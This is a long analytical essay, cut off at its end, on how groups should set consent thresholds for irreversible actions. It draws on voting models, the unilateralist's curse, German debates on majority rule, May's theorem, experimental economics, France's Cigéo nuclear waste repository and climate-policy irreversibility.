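Adding voters does not filter out errors that they all share. Suppose half the variance of each person's score comes from a shared error, perhaps because everyone relies on the same climate model, and half from that person's own error. In a very large group, the individual errors cancel out but the shared error remains, so a simple majority still approves 7.9 percent of bad projects. The group can lower this rate only by requiring a larger share of voters to approve.

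| *L* | Best share of approvals | Bad projects that pass | Good projects that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.9% | 92% |
| 10 | 79% | 1.3% | 73% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 42% |

In this example, a narrow majority means that the project looks only slightly better than doing nothing, and a small shared error could explain that. If 95 percent approve, only a very large shared error could make a bad project look that good. Shared error makes each additional voter less useful, but it also gives a large electorate a reason to require broad agreement before an irreversible action.

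But broad agreement can also be a warning sign. Suppose the five actors all copy the same adviser in one case out of ten and judge independently in the rest. If the adviser is wrong 15.9 percent of the time, bad projects pass under unanimity 1.6 percent of the time instead of 0.01 percent. Five approvals then give odds of only 29 to 1 that a project is good, while four approvals and one refusal still give 149 to 1, because a refusal means they did not all copy the adviser. If the loss from a bad project is more than 29 times the gain from a good one, five approvals are not enough to justify going ahead.

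These two examples have different implications for a threshold, but both are reasons to ask people with different sources of information. For example, two laboratories that have each run their own cage trials of a gene drive can catch each other's mistakes. Bostrom and his colleagues similarly expect a majority vote to reduce systematic bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent.

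The choice of voters can create a shared error. A vote among those able to take an action may leave out people who could have developed the ability but decided against it because they thought the action was harmful. Suppose twenty laboratories considered building a gene drive and only the six most optimistic did so. A unanimous vote by those six to release it would be much weaker evidence than it seemed, because their optimism is the reason they have a vote. Bostrom and his colleagues think this objection has some merit, but note that those able to act are often easy to identify. A rule for irreversible actions could meet the objection by adding reviewers with relevant knowledge who have never invested in the project.

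### Deciding when to stop looking

The examples so far treat the evidence as fixed, but a group can often keep investigating before it votes. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) models a group whose members all see the same evidence as it arrives and can vote for either of two options or abstain. The process ends when one option has enough votes. Members differ in how impatient they are and how much they favour one option over the other.

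Under majority rule, one very impatient member can make the whole group rush. Suppose a group of three needs two votes to decide, and one member will vote for whichever option looks better at the moment. A second member leans towards refusal but would like more evidence. If she waits and the evidence shifts slightly, the impatient member may join the third member and approve the action too early. She therefore votes to refuse at once, while the impatient member will still support her. The third member has the same reason to hurry towards approval, so the group may decide after looking at almost no evidence.

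Requiring a supermajority prevents this because a few impatient members are no longer enough to complete the required majority. It tends to make groups deliberate for too long, but in one of Chan and Suen's examples almost everyone except the impatient members prefers it to majority rule when the evidence is fairly balanced. Under unanimity, one extremely patient member can keep the group deliberating indefinitely. When members differ only in their patience, or only in which option they favour, most of them prefer simple majority.

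This gives some support to a high threshold short of unanimity. But in Chan and Suen's model, accepting an option takes as many votes as rejecting it, and either decision is final. If a group can reconsider a refusal, it has more reason to require a supermajority for approval than for refusal, because a premature refusal then does less damage than a premature approval.

### Lone actors in history

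History seems to count against the principle of conformity. Bostrom and his colleagues concede that mavericks and dissidents have often brought about progress that their contemporaries would have rejected. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, cites this concession to argue that acting alone does more good than harm.

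Bostrom and his colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier scholars were often too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse could have brought a timid society closer to the right amount of independent action. Scientists now win honours for being original and first, so there may be much less timidity to offset.

The historical record is also poor evidence about irreversible actions if most past mistakes were recoverable. A society could gain from a hundred experiments by people acting alone because it could abandon the fifty that failed. That would support a right to act alone when the action is reversible, but it would leave open whether anyone should take an irreversible action alone.

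Ellsberg's case remains difficult for a two-tier rule, because nobody can make published documents secret again. A rule based only on reversibility would have put his leak in the upper tier, where his colleagues would probably have stopped it. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that a wider group of voters, including people outside the government, might have approved. But Ellsberg could not have asked them without revealing much of what was in the papers. A rule that covers disclosures would therefore need a separate procedure for secrets, perhaps a panel of outsiders who could read them in confidence.

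## Why people who will be bound for good may be owed a larger say

Voters who knew all the facts could still want different things, and some of them would lose. One common reason for losers to accept majority rule is that they can win a later vote and change the result. Andrae quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski: "The essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively." Opponents of an irreversible step can't undo it by winning later, so they may have a claim to a larger say beforehand. This claim concerns legitimacy, meaning whether the losers have a duty to accept the outcome. It would hold even if the step were best for the group as a whole.

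### The German debate

In the early 1980s, many West Germans protested against nuclear power and the stationing of new NATO missiles. In an advance printing of the introduction to *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie*, Guggenberger and Offe (1983) conceded that clear majorities probably still supported policies of growth and technical change. But they questioned how much a majority counts when a minority believes a policy threatens everyone's survival.

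Guggenberger and Offe start from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people form a political community by unanimous agreement and, in doing so, agree to obey its majority from then on. They conclude that a majority's authority depends on an earlier sense of belonging together, which some decisions can destroy. In their view, majority decisions preserve differences within a society because they are always open to revision. Winning an election gives a government a mandate narrowly limited in subject and time, and nobody may "change the world" with 51 percent of the vote.

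In a passage quoted by Andrae, Offe (2003, *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*) writes that nuclear waste will shape the lives of future generations for millennia, literally as a fact of nature. He names decisions about armaments as a similar case. The 1983 text does not propose a particular threshold, but it contrasts rigid majority voting with negotiation and contract-like agreements between the parties to a dispute.

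The legal scholar Reinhold Zippelius (1987), in *Zur Rechtfertigung des Mehrheitsprinzips in der Demokratie*, replied that a society most needs a binding procedure for questions of survival, because people are unlikely to fight a civil war over minor ones. If the majority is not allowed to decide such questions, a minority that claims to see further must decide them, and other minorities can make the same claim. Someone who rejects the whole political order should have the right to leave the country but not to override the majority.

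This reply works well against protesters who decide for themselves when a majority no longer binds them. It is less effective against a two-thirds rule known in advance, which is a binding procedure and settles who decides, just as majority rule does. Under such a rule a minority can block a plan but can't impose one. Blocking was still a significant power in the missile dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether deploying the missiles or refusing them made war more likely. The right to leave also offers little protection against radioactive fallout, which crosses borders.

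Zippelius defends simple majority but grants that a majority entitled to decide may still be prudent to hold back, because a state becomes less stable as the groups that refuse to accept its decisions grow larger, more persistent and more committed. An irreversible decision gives its opponents a lasting grievance, so even supporters of his view have a practical reason to seek wider agreement.

### Testing the premises

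The argument for a larger say has four steps:

- Losers have a duty to accept a majority decision only if they have a fair chance of reversing it later.
- An irreversible decision takes that chance away.
- The majority therefore needs some other justification for binding the losers.
- Wider agreement provides that justification.

The claim that losers have a duty to comply only if they can reverse the decision is too strong. Zippelius bases majority rule on the equal moral standing of every person and on the need for peace, and neither depends on a later vote. But he accepts that minorities find decisions easier to live with when they can criticize and work to change them. If the chance of reversal is one reason among several to comply, losing it weakens the duty without ending it. That is enough to support a higher threshold for irreversible decisions, but it doesn't show that a simple majority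 has no authority over them.

It is also unclear what counts as a fair chance. Suppose a fifth of a country's voters speak a minority language and everyone else always votes against their schools. Parliament could reverse the decision every year, but the minority will never have enough votes to win. If a fair chance must be a realistic one, reversible decisions against a permanent minority are as doubtful as irreversible ones. If a legal right to try again is enough, both the minority and anyone who opposes a law with permanent effects have a fair chance, as long as a later parliament can repeal the law.

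Andrae separates these two matters by distinguishing whether a law can be revised from whether its consequences can be reversed. He quotes the legal scholar Hasso Hofmann, who held that revisability can sensibly mean only that a later change of course remains possible. By Hofmann's standard a majority may adopt nuclear power, because a later one can close the plants even though it can't get rid of the waste. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, and the United States withdrew the missiles within a decade of their arrival, so the losing side in each dispute of the early 1980s later saw the policy reversed.

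Hofmann's standard is too lenient for a consent rule, since it would let a majority flood a valley as long as a later majority could stop building dams. The opposite standard, that every consequence must be reversible, would rule out almost all government. The losers' claim is strongest for permanent losses above some minimum size, which the upper tier must cover anyway for other reasons. The missiles show that this category has to include risks. Their opponents feared an irreversible nuclear war more than the missiles themselves, which could be removed.

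### A higher threshold, a ban or compensation

Even if the majority needs a further justification, wider agreement may not provide it. With a threshold of 80 percent, 80 people can still bind 20 others permanently. If each of those 20 has a personal right not to be bound this way, a higher threshold reduces the number of people wronged but does nothing for those who are still bound, so the argument leads to requiring unanimity.

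One danger of requiring unanimity is that members can abuse their veto. Steffani (1983), in *Zur Vereinbarkeit von Basisdemokratie und parlamentarischer Demokratie*, relays an activist's account of small groups in the West German protest movement that tried replacing majority voting with consensus. A member who disagreed could accept the result despite doubts, stand aside without stopping the others, or veto the decision, in which case discussion continued until the member withdrew the veto. The veto was meant to protect individuals from unreasonable demands, but over time members increasingly used it to extort the majority, force others to pay attention to them and prolong discussions until everyone else gave in.

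This is one participant's account, with no figures, and the groups did not limit the veto to irreversible matters. A veto that members could use only a few times in a generation might cause less trouble, but it might also be worth more to someone who wanted to sell it. Letting members stand aside seems more useful for an upper tier, because they can record serious doubts without blocking the group. A rule could require a large majority of yes votes among those who take a position and let the rest stand aside.

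The argument best supports a ban when a decision would destroy the conditions that make majority rule legitimate. Zippelius holds that a majority may not abolish human dignity or anyone's continuing right to take part as an equal, because majority rule rests on both. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law forbids any majority to abolish these principles. By this reasoning, 95 percent of voters may not permanently disenfranchise the other 5 percent. The reasoning doesn't extend to every irreversible act, because people who lose a vote on a dam, for example, can still vote on everything else.

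Compensation can settle complaints about losses that money can replace, such as a flooded harvest. But it can't restore the chance to reverse a decision, and people haven't consented to an offer they weren't allowed to refuse. Compensation justifies the loss of a sacred grove or a burial ground only if the people who value the place freely accept the deal.

Anyone making this argument also has to decide whose agreement matters. In a hypothetical region of 100,000 voters, a proposed dam would flood a valley where 2,000 of them live. Even requiring 90 percent approval across the region would not protect the valley, because its residents are only 2 percent of the voters. Requiring two thirds of the valley's own voters to agree would protect them, but it would also let 667 people stop a project that the other 99,333 want. The residents could use that power to demand far more than their homes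 are worth.

A separate vote among the people who must bear a permanent loss answers their complaint better than a higher threshold for everyone. Somebody must then decide who belongs to that group. Guggenberger and Offe refer to people who *believe* that a decision affects their fundamental interests, but almost any determined opponent could claim that. A map of the reservoir clearly shows whom the dam would affect. A gene drive or a nuclear war could affect everyone, so a separate vote would be the same as a general one.

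### May's theorem and the status quo

The best-known formal argument for simple majority is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. It concerns a vote between two options and sets four conditions:

- The rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- The result does not depend on who cast which vote (anonymity).
- If every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality).
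- If the vote is tied and one person moves towards an option, that option wins, and further support never makes it lose (positive responsiveness).

Only simple majority meets all four. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. When the sides are equal, switching every vote leaves the numbers unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that a single extra vote must break the tie.

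Supermajority rules violate neutrality by favouring one side of a vote. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* gives the example of a three-fifths rule for new public spending, under which a bare majority can block the spending but not approve it. The essay accepts this bias and argues that it only needs a good reason, much as people who know they overeat put extra obstacles between themselves and food. It adds that constitutional provisions should be of higher quality than ordinary laws because they are harder to remove. This defence is about results, so a critic who values equal treatment of the two sides for its own sake could reject it.

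A defender of the upper tier can accept the value of neutrality and still argue for a higher threshold. May's theorem covers a single vote, but supporters of an irreversible step can often try again after a defeat, while its opponents can't. Suppose there are up to five independent votes and each side has an even chance in each one. Under simple majority, the step has a 97 percent chance of going ahead (1 − 0.5⁵), because its opponents must win all five votes to stop it. If every share of supporters from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely at each vote, a threshold of about 87 percent would give the two sides equal chances over the five votes. With enough additional votes, even that threshold would favour the step.

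The reply fails if a proposal comes up only once, because opponents then have no disadvantage for the threshold to correct. It also doesn't answer the complaint, which Moldovanu and Rosar report, that a supermajority rule lets a minority impose the status quo on a majority that wants change. They consider this particularly harmful when change would be better for society in most periods and the old arrangement could last a very long time.

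Their two-sided margin would restore neutrality, because a final yes and a final no need the same lead. It gives up positive responsiveness, since an extra vote changes nothing while the result stays between the two margins. The status quo continues whenever neither side reaches its margin, so the procedure is less even-handed in practice than in theory.

The objection is most serious when the status quo is unjust. Suppose a country where only landowners vote is considering giving everyone the vote, which would be very hard to reverse. If the change needs a two-thirds majority, just over a third of the landowners can keep everyone else from voting. The argument from reversal doesn't support these landowners, because the excluded people never had a chance to change the existing arrangement and so, by that argument, have no duty to accept it. A rule based on the argument should exempt changes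 that give a vote to people who are already subject to the law. The higher threshold would still protect other injustices, such as an unfair distribution of land among people who can all vote.

### People who are not yet born

Most of the people bound by a lasting decision may not exist when voters make it. If a complete change of electorate takes 50 years, a decision that lasts a century binds two electorates, and today's voters are half of those affected. A decision that lasts ten thousand years binds 200, and today's voters are half a percent of those affected, so even their unanimous agreement leaves out almost everyone. A project that benefits all living voters and harms only later people will pass at any threshold.

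Moldovanu and Rosar quote the biologist Richard Dawkins, who defended a two-thirds requirement for Brexit by arguing that voters have no right to bind future generations to a passing mood. A higher threshold can help future people indirectly. If a quarter of voters think mainly of their descendants, a threshold above 75 percent gives them a veto. But Andrae reports that Offe doubts such concern reaches very far, since people can at most meet their great-grandchildren and need not fear blame from anyone born later. Andrae also notes that older voters outnumber younger ones in an ageing society.

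Andrae suggests imagining a vote by all living and future members of the community. This helps in easy cases. Nearly everyone born since smallpox was eradicated would presumably have voted to eradicate it, so irreversibility alone doesn't make future people object. In harder cases, nobody knows how future people would vote, and the decision itself may shape what they value.

A proxy, an official who votes or speaks for future people, would make this imagined vote real. If proxies had votes in proportion to the people they represented, they would cast 199 of every 200 votes on the ten-thousand-year decision, and appointed officials would rule the country. Giving one official a veto avoids that result but brings back the question of who decides. Zippelius argues that anyone who claims to represent the people's true will must prove it by winning public arguments and elections, but the unborn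 can never vote for or against their proxy. Letting the proxy demand evidence or a second vote would be safer than letting the proxy decide.

Mandatory delay gives some future voters a say. If voters' ages are spread evenly from 18 to 78, a third of the voters in a second vote 20 years later could not have voted in the first. Two votes a couple of years apart would add far fewer new voters. Because a later government would share the credit, a long delay may also discourage politicians from using irreversible projects to secure their own reputations, a motive that Andrae discusses. But people born in 500 years would still have no vote, and 20 years is a long time to wait for a worthwhile project.

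Of these methods, only limits on what anyone may decide can protect people in the distant future without guessing their opinions, but such limits also bind those people. North Carolina's constitution of 1776 declared that its bill of rights "ought never to be violated on any pretense whatsoever", and Andrae mentions early constitutions in Arkansas, Pennsylvania and Tennessee with provisions that were to remain "forever inviolate". All four states have since replaced those constitutions. A legal limit is usually easier to undo than the harm it prevents. A later generation can repeal a ban on destroying a habitat but can't bring back the species lost with it.

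The best limits keep choices open instead of fixing a policy. A ban on abolishing elections leaves later people free to choose their own taxes and energy supply, whereas a permanent tax rate does not. There should be few such limits, because the people who write them can also be wrong, and a large majority should be able to repeal all but the most basic after a delay. For other long-lasting decisions, a second vote after a delay seems better than a proxy's veto, and the proxy's job could be to request that vote.

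## Letting reversible projects go ahead on one actor's decision

People who can still reverse a decision have less claim to a larger say in it. This supports requiring consent from fewer actors for reversible projects, but not letting one actor decide alone. The voting models don't support letting one actor decide either, and the five-actor table supports it only when a bad project can be undone with almost no loss. A right to start projects alone therefore needs support from something those calculations left out, such as the effort of reaching agreement or what people can learn only by trying.

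### The cost of reaching a decision

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock treat the choice of a threshold as a balance between two costs. External costs are what a person expects to lose because of other people's decisions. Decision costs are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement.

External costs fall as more people must agree, and they reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can refuse a decision that would harm them. Decision costs rise with the threshold, most steeply near unanimity. If all ten voters must agree, each can hold out for most of the gain, but if any seven are enough, the others can replace a voter who demands too much. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

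An invented example shows how this can justify two tiers. Suppose each required signature takes the river towns one unit of effort and halves the loss they expect from bad projects. If they would expect to lose 800 units with no signatures, requiring nine minimizes the sum of effort and expected loss. If they would expect to lose 8 units, the best number is two or three. If they would expect to lose only 1 unit, perhaps because crews can easily remove the barrier, requiring none is best.

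Buchanan and Tullock also conclude that different activities need different thresholds, but they sort activities by how severely a decision could hurt someone. They favour near-unanimity for decisions that change people's property rights. Their example is a zoning board, which may need almost all nearby owners to agree before it changes how someone may use a plot of land. A reversible decision could also call for near-unanimity if it did enough damage while it lasted.

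They also warn against a rule that lets any person order collective action. If any resident could order road repairs at public expense, each would weigh the benefit of a smoother street against only a small share of its cost, and the town would repair far too many roads. Private action usually does less damage because property law limits what people may do to one another. An initiative right should therefore let a town put up a barrier on its own land with its own money, but not charge its neighbours for it.

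The case for acting alone is easiest to make when all the possible harm falls on the actor. External costs are then zero without anyone else's agreement, so asking for signatures only adds work. The flood barrier doesn't meet this condition, because the neighbour's fields may flood.

### Learning by trying

Asking more people is also less useful when nobody yet knows the answer. If the towns can only find out where the water will go by running the barrier through a wet season, collecting ten signatures beforehand may provide little more information than collecting one.

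*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2010) analyses groups that vote continually on whether to keep trying something new. The old arrangement gives everyone a steady payoff *s*, while the new one gives winners *g* on average and losers nothing. Winners learn that they are winners when their first gain arrives, at a random time. People still waiting become steadily more pessimistic.

A lone decision-maker keeps trying even when the expected payoff is below *s*, because a discovery would bring benefits for years. She stops when her chance of being a winner falls to

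μ*s* / (μ*g* + *g* − *s*)

where μ is the discount rate divided by the speed at which winners find out. In one of Strulovici's illustrations, *s* is 1, *g* is 10 and μ is 0.1, so she stops at 1 percent. A very large group voting by simple majority stops at 10 percent, as though its members placed no value on learning.

Sharing power over a project makes trying it less attractive for two reasons. People who turn out to benefit may see the others end the project, which Strulovici calls winner frustration. People who turn out to lose may be unable to end it because the winners have become the majority, which he calls the loser trap.

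The resulting loss can be large. Suppose, with the same figures, that half of a very large population would gain. By the time people still waiting have only a 10 percent chance of gaining, about 44 percent of the population know they are winners. The other 56 percent then vote to stop, although the project would give people an average of 5 units each, compared with 1 under the old arrangement.

Requiring unanimity to continue can make a trial longer or shorter. It removes the loser trap, so people have less reason to fear starting. In an invented example, five people each receive 1 unit a year. A project would instead give winners 1.3 units a year and losers nothing, and each person has a 40 percent chance of winning. Under simple majority, they would refuse even a free test that immediately revealed who would win and lose, because each would expect to be about 0.04 units a year worse off.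 Under unanimity, they would accept the test, although the project would continue afterward only 1 percent of the time.

But unanimity makes winner frustration worse. With the earlier figures, if one of three voters is already a known winner, the other two continue under simple majority until their chance of winning falls to about 1.1 percent. Under unanimity they stop before it falls to 5 percent, because a single loser could end the project for everyone.

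Strulovici shows that a group can correct the bias by requiring more votes to continue as time passes, because more people should have discovered gains by then if the project is good. Suppose ten people receive 1 unit each without a project, which would give 4 units to each winner and nothing to the others. The project is worth keeping permanently if at least three people win, so the number of votes required could start very low and rise to three. Of these models, this one comes closest to supporting a start by one actor, but the group has to fix the schedule in advance. If people can reset the requirement at each vote, those who have gained nothing will ignore the gains of those who have.

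The bias towards stopping early also depends on the kind of news people receive. When the news is about accidents, people who have escaped harm may continue too long because they ignore those already hurt. The flood barrier fits this case better, since the first to discover its effects may be the farmers whose fields are under water.

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simpler version of the model on 96 students at George Mason University. Groups of three chose whether to start a risky project and later whether to adopt it. Each student had an even chance of being a winner. If the group adopted the project, winners earned 500 tokens and losers 50; otherwise everyone earned 350. At each of two stages, winners who did not yet know they were winners had an even chance of finding out. Half the students could vote to stop after the first stage, while the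 others had to continue to the final vote. Everyone played 15 rounds, with the groups reshuffled each time.

In theory, groups without the halfway vote should have done better, because a majority would use that vote to abandon the project whenever exactly one member had good news. In practice, groups abandoned it in only a third of those cases. Many students with no good news voted for the project anyway, including at the final vote, and the halfway vote stopped some of these mistakes. When only one member had good news by the end, groups with a halfway vote adopted the project 22 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for groups without one.

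Freer and colleagues estimate that groups with a halfway vote earned about 3 tokens a round less than they would have by playing safe, while groups without one earned about 14 less. In the last five rounds, the groups with the vote gained 8 tokens compared with playing safe, while the others lost 1. This is some evidence for making it easy to stop, but the overall difference is only about 1 percent of the 1,050 tokens a group earned by playing safe. Even perfect voting would have gained a group only about 47 tokens a round, so the experiment is a weak guide to trials that could bring large benefits.

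### Four safeguards

Letting one actor start a project alone is easier to defend if others can stop it, the actor posts a bond, the permission expires, and the project starts small.

A right to stop the project protects people from an actor who keeps the gains while they bear the losses. Letting any one neighbour stop it would amount to requiring unanimity. If ten neighbours judge as well as the ten actors in the first example, at least one will object to a good project by mistake 65 percent of the time, but three or more will do so only 7 percent of the time. If the barrier floods only two farms out of ten, however, three objections may be hard to find. A rule could therefore let any three neighbours stop the project, or any one who proves serious damage. This safeguard fails when harm is slow or hidden, because neighbours won't object to damage they haven't noticed.

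Stopping a project should take fewer votes than starting it. If both require 60 percent and support falls from 60 to 45 percent, the project continues because only 55 percent want to end it. Stopping a project by mistake is also usually less harmful than continuing one by mistake, because the actor can propose a stopped project again, while a harmful project does more damage every month. Weitzman's rule similarly requires three quarters of the votes to raise the level of geoengineering and one quarter to lower it.

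If one actor can start a project alone, stopping it cannot require fewer votes than starting it did. An expiry date solves this by ending the project without a vote. It also means that supporters must organise to renew the project, rather than opponents having to organise to stop it. Renewal should require more people than the start did, in line with Strulovici's rising threshold.

An expiry date works badly if renewal becomes routine, or if the term is too long or too short. Strulovici points out that committing to a policy for a fixed term is equivalent to voting less often, and if the term covers the project's whole life, people cannot act on what they learn. A permit for the barrier that lasts only one dry summer will expire before anyone has learned where the water goes.

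A bond is money that the actor deposits in advance and loses if others have to pay for undoing the project. It prevents the actor from profiting from success while leaving others to pay for failure. The bond should cover the highest plausible cost of undoing the project. Suppose undoing it has a 90 percent chance of costing 10 units and a 10 percent chance of costing 200. The average is 29 units, but a bond of that size would leave 171 unpaid if the cost turned out to be 200. A small town might not have 200 units, but an insurer that covers many projects could guarantee the full amount for a premium somewhat above 29.

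A bond gives a selfish actor a reason to be careful, but it has little effect on an overconfident one. If twenty towns are each considering building a harmful barrier, the most optimistic town may still post the bond because it expects to get the money back. A bond also can't replace a life or a sacred grove.

A cap on scale limits the damage a project can do before people learn how it works. The town might put up 30 metres of barrier in the first flood season, 200 metres in the next, and the full kilometre only if the neighbours' fields stay dry. But 30 metres may divert too little water to show whether a longer barrier would flood those fields. Many actors could also stay below their individual caps while their projects add up to a large one, so the cap should apply to the combined size of all similar projects on the river.

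### France's nuclear waste repository

Cigéo is a planned repository for France's most dangerous radioactive waste, 500 metres underground near Bure, in the east of the country. No single actor can start it, but it shows how similar safeguards might work for a project that is meant to become irreversible eventually.

Article L. 542-10-1 of the French environmental code requires the nuclear waste repository to remain reversible for at least a hundred years. During that time, later generations must be able to change the plan and retrieve waste already underground. Only an act of parliament can authorise final closure, which is the irreversible step. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves safety case for French repository* reports that the initial commissioning will cover only a pilot phase.

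As of September 2026, Cigéo did not yet have its creation licence. According to the environmental inspectorate IGEDD, the project received its declaration of public utility in 2022 and an environmental permit in July 2025, and the nuclear safety regulator gave its opinion on the licence application in November 2025. A public inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026. About sixty citizens and 28 associations had asked a court to suspend it, but the court let it proceed. Boursorama's *Déchets radioactifs* reports that the challengers wanted the inquiry to last 90 days instead of 45, and wanted consultation with Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany.

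La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo* reports 1,528 contributions in favour and 1,548 against. Contributors chose whether to take part, so the near tie is weak evidence of public opinion as a whole. The inquiry commission gave a favourable opinion with two reservations. It wants a review of the project's reversibility sent to Parliament every five years and a pilot phase limited to 6,000 waste packages in a restricted underground area. La Gazette France expects the decree authorising the repository in 2027, while IGEDD gives 2028.

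The reviews will be useful only if Parliament can act on them. Anccli (2026), which represents local information committees at French nuclear sites, summarised a workshop on the purpose of the reviews. Participants concluded that the reviews should regularly assess the evidence that the project is still reversible, support Parliament's decisions and involve the public.

The nearest equivalent to a bond is the money that the waste producers, mainly EDF, Orano and the CEA, must set aside. Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires* explains that the state's new cost estimate of €33.36 billion will determine the amount. Andra, the agency in charge of the project, has noted that the costs of construction, operation and dismantling over more than 150 years are hard to estimate. To work as a full bond, the money would also have to cover retrieving the waste packages. Otherwise, a later generation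 that wanted to bring the waste back up would have to pay for it.

Reversal will become less attractive as the work proceeds. Initial construction should take about 20 years, and the first waste should arrive from 2050. By then, reviewers will be examining a facility on which France is expected to have spent €9.74 billion. The inquiry commission also recommended further work on long-term storage, which could give a later Parliament somewhere else to put the waste.

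### How reversible projects harden

Once money has been spent, it can make sense to finish a project that nobody should have started. Suppose a barrier costs 100 units and brings 60 in benefits. After the town has spent 50, finishing costs another 50 and brings 60, so even a council that ignores its past spending should continue if it can't recover the money. An actor who expects opposition therefore has a reason to spend quickly. A cap on scale helps by limiting how much the actor can spend before the first review.

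People who come to depend on a project also make it harder to undo. If the barrier stands for ten years, families may build houses on the land it keeps dry. The neighbour's fields still flood, but removing the barrier would now flood the houses. These families will probably oppose removal, and they may become more influential as they prosper. Strulovici warns that if winners gain political power, they may keep a project going when it does more harm than good.

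Solar geoengineering can become hard to reverse even if nobody builds anything that depends on it. Reflective particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two, so people can end the cooling just by not adding more. But the particles only mask the warming caused by greenhouse gases. Suppose they offset 0.2 degrees of additional warming per decade for fifty years. If the programme then ended suddenly, temperatures would rise by up to about one degree, much of it within a decade or two. Plants, animals and farmers would have far less time to adapt than if the warming had come gradually.

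A slow phase-out would avoid the sudden warming, but it could take decades, and somebody would have to keep the programme running during that time. A one-year trial has almost nothing to phase out, while a programme that has run for fifty years may be nearly impossible to end quickly. Whether geoengineering is reversible therefore depends on how much people have done and for how long.

An assessor should therefore choose a project's tier by estimating how hard the project would be to undo at the end of the permitted term, and should repeat the estimate before each renewal. If another term would make the project too hard to undo, continuing should require upper-tier consent, and the vote has to take place while stopping is still easy. Voters could still refuse consent fifty years into a geoengineering programme, but they would then have to accept either rapid warming or a phase-out lasting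 decades.

### When the policy is reversible but the losses are not

A city that stops running ambulances at night to save money can restore the service the next day, but it can't bring back anyone who died waiting for an ambulance. That would be true even if all four safeguards worked as intended, so that the trial covered one district and expired after six months, residents could end it early, and the bond compensated the families.

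Such a policy belongs in the upper tier if its permanent losses exceed the threshold that keeps ordinary activities, such as road building, out of that tier. The assessor therefore has to count what people may lose before anyone stops the project. A simple estimate is the number of people exposed, multiplied by the added yearly risk and by the time it takes to notice the harm and stop. If the ambulance trial adds a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for 10,000 people and takes six months to stop, the expected toll is five deaths, compared with 0.1 if only 200 people are exposed.

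Reducing the expected number of deaths doesn't give the city a right to impose the risk. Medical researchers ask each participant for consent even when a drug trial is small. A city can't easily do the same because it doesn't know who will need an ambulance, so the people at risk should have a vote before the trial starts, even if the city could cancel the policy in a day. A small trial also makes it easier to place the risk on people with little influence. If the city tests every cut in the same poor district, each trial may stay below the minimum size while the district's residents bear all the permanent losses. The assessor should therefore add up the risks that repeated trials impose on the same people.

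## When waiting or blocking is itself irreversible

A policy that people can cancel may still do permanent harm, as the ambulance cuts show, and so can blocking a policy. Suppose the last twenty birds of a species live in one forest, and biologists want to catch them all for a breeding programme. The birds' offspring may never learn to live in the wild, so the proposal belongs in the upper tier. If six voters out of ten support it and the threshold is seven, the birds stay where they are, and the species may die out because of a choice that only four voters wanted.

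A high threshold protects the status quo. Defending it by the value of waiting assumes that voters can still approve the step later, which they can't if the birds have died out in the meantime. Sunstein similarly objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course, including doing nothing, when there are serious risks on every side. Requiring seven votes for each option doesn't help, because a six-to-four vote would approve neither, and the birds would still end up either in cages or in the forest.

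### Climate policy

A country that delays cutting its greenhouse gas emissions adds to a stock that can stay in the atmosphere for centuries. But if it builds cleaner power stations and the danger turns out to be small, it can't get its money back. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the tension between the two. People who expect to learn more about the danger may want to emit less today to avoid irreversible damage, or to invest less in pollution control to avoid wasting capital.

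In an invented example, a country can buy clean equipment for 50 units today or wait ten years, by which time scientists will know whether warming is dangerous. There is an even chance that it is. If so, the emissions from the ten years of waiting do 40 units of permanent harm, and the country then buys the equipment anyway. Buying today costs 50, while waiting costs ½ × (40 + 50), or 45, so the country should wait. If the emissions would do 60 units of harm, waiting would cost 55 and the country should buy today. Leaving out discounting, it should act now if

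*p* × *e* > (1 − *p*) × *k*

where *p* is the chance that warming is dangerous, *e* is the permanent harm from emissions during the wait if it is, and *k* is the money the country can't recover if it isn't. If the country could resell the equipment for half its price, *k* would fall to 25, and it should buy today even when *e* is 40. If it could cheaply remove carbon from the air, *e* would fall to the cost of doing so.

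In some models, past emissions limit later choices only once they exceed a certain level. Suppose the safe total is either 40 or 100 units of emissions, and nobody yet knows which. A country that emits 30 units while it waits can still stay within either total. It might regret its irreversible emissions only if they exceed 40 units, whereas money spent on equipment is at risk from the first power station. Such models often favour smaller cuts today, but they assume that the country can later cut emissions as sharply as it likes.

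*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that Epstein's earlier results can't settle whether expected learning favours caution, because even the simplest model of global warming meets neither the condition under which it does nor the one under which it favours the opposite. Times Higher Education reported that the Ulphs' work challenged the case for immediate emissions cuts and that they thought higher emissions might even be beneficial. Their theoretical result is narrower, because it concerns only how the prospect of better information changes today's best policy.

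The answer also depends on how much people know. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find no simple effect when uncertainty is small, because lasting pollution and sunk investment have opposite effects. The answer can also change over time. Solar panels have become much cheaper since the 1990s, which lowers *k* for a given cut, and three decades of emissions have used up part of any safe total.

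A two-tier rule makes the choice of default very important. Suppose ten countries need seven votes to change course. Four countries can block any cuts if the default is to keep emitting, or prevent the others from burning fuel if the default is to stop, so neither default keeps every option open.

### The last smallpox viruses

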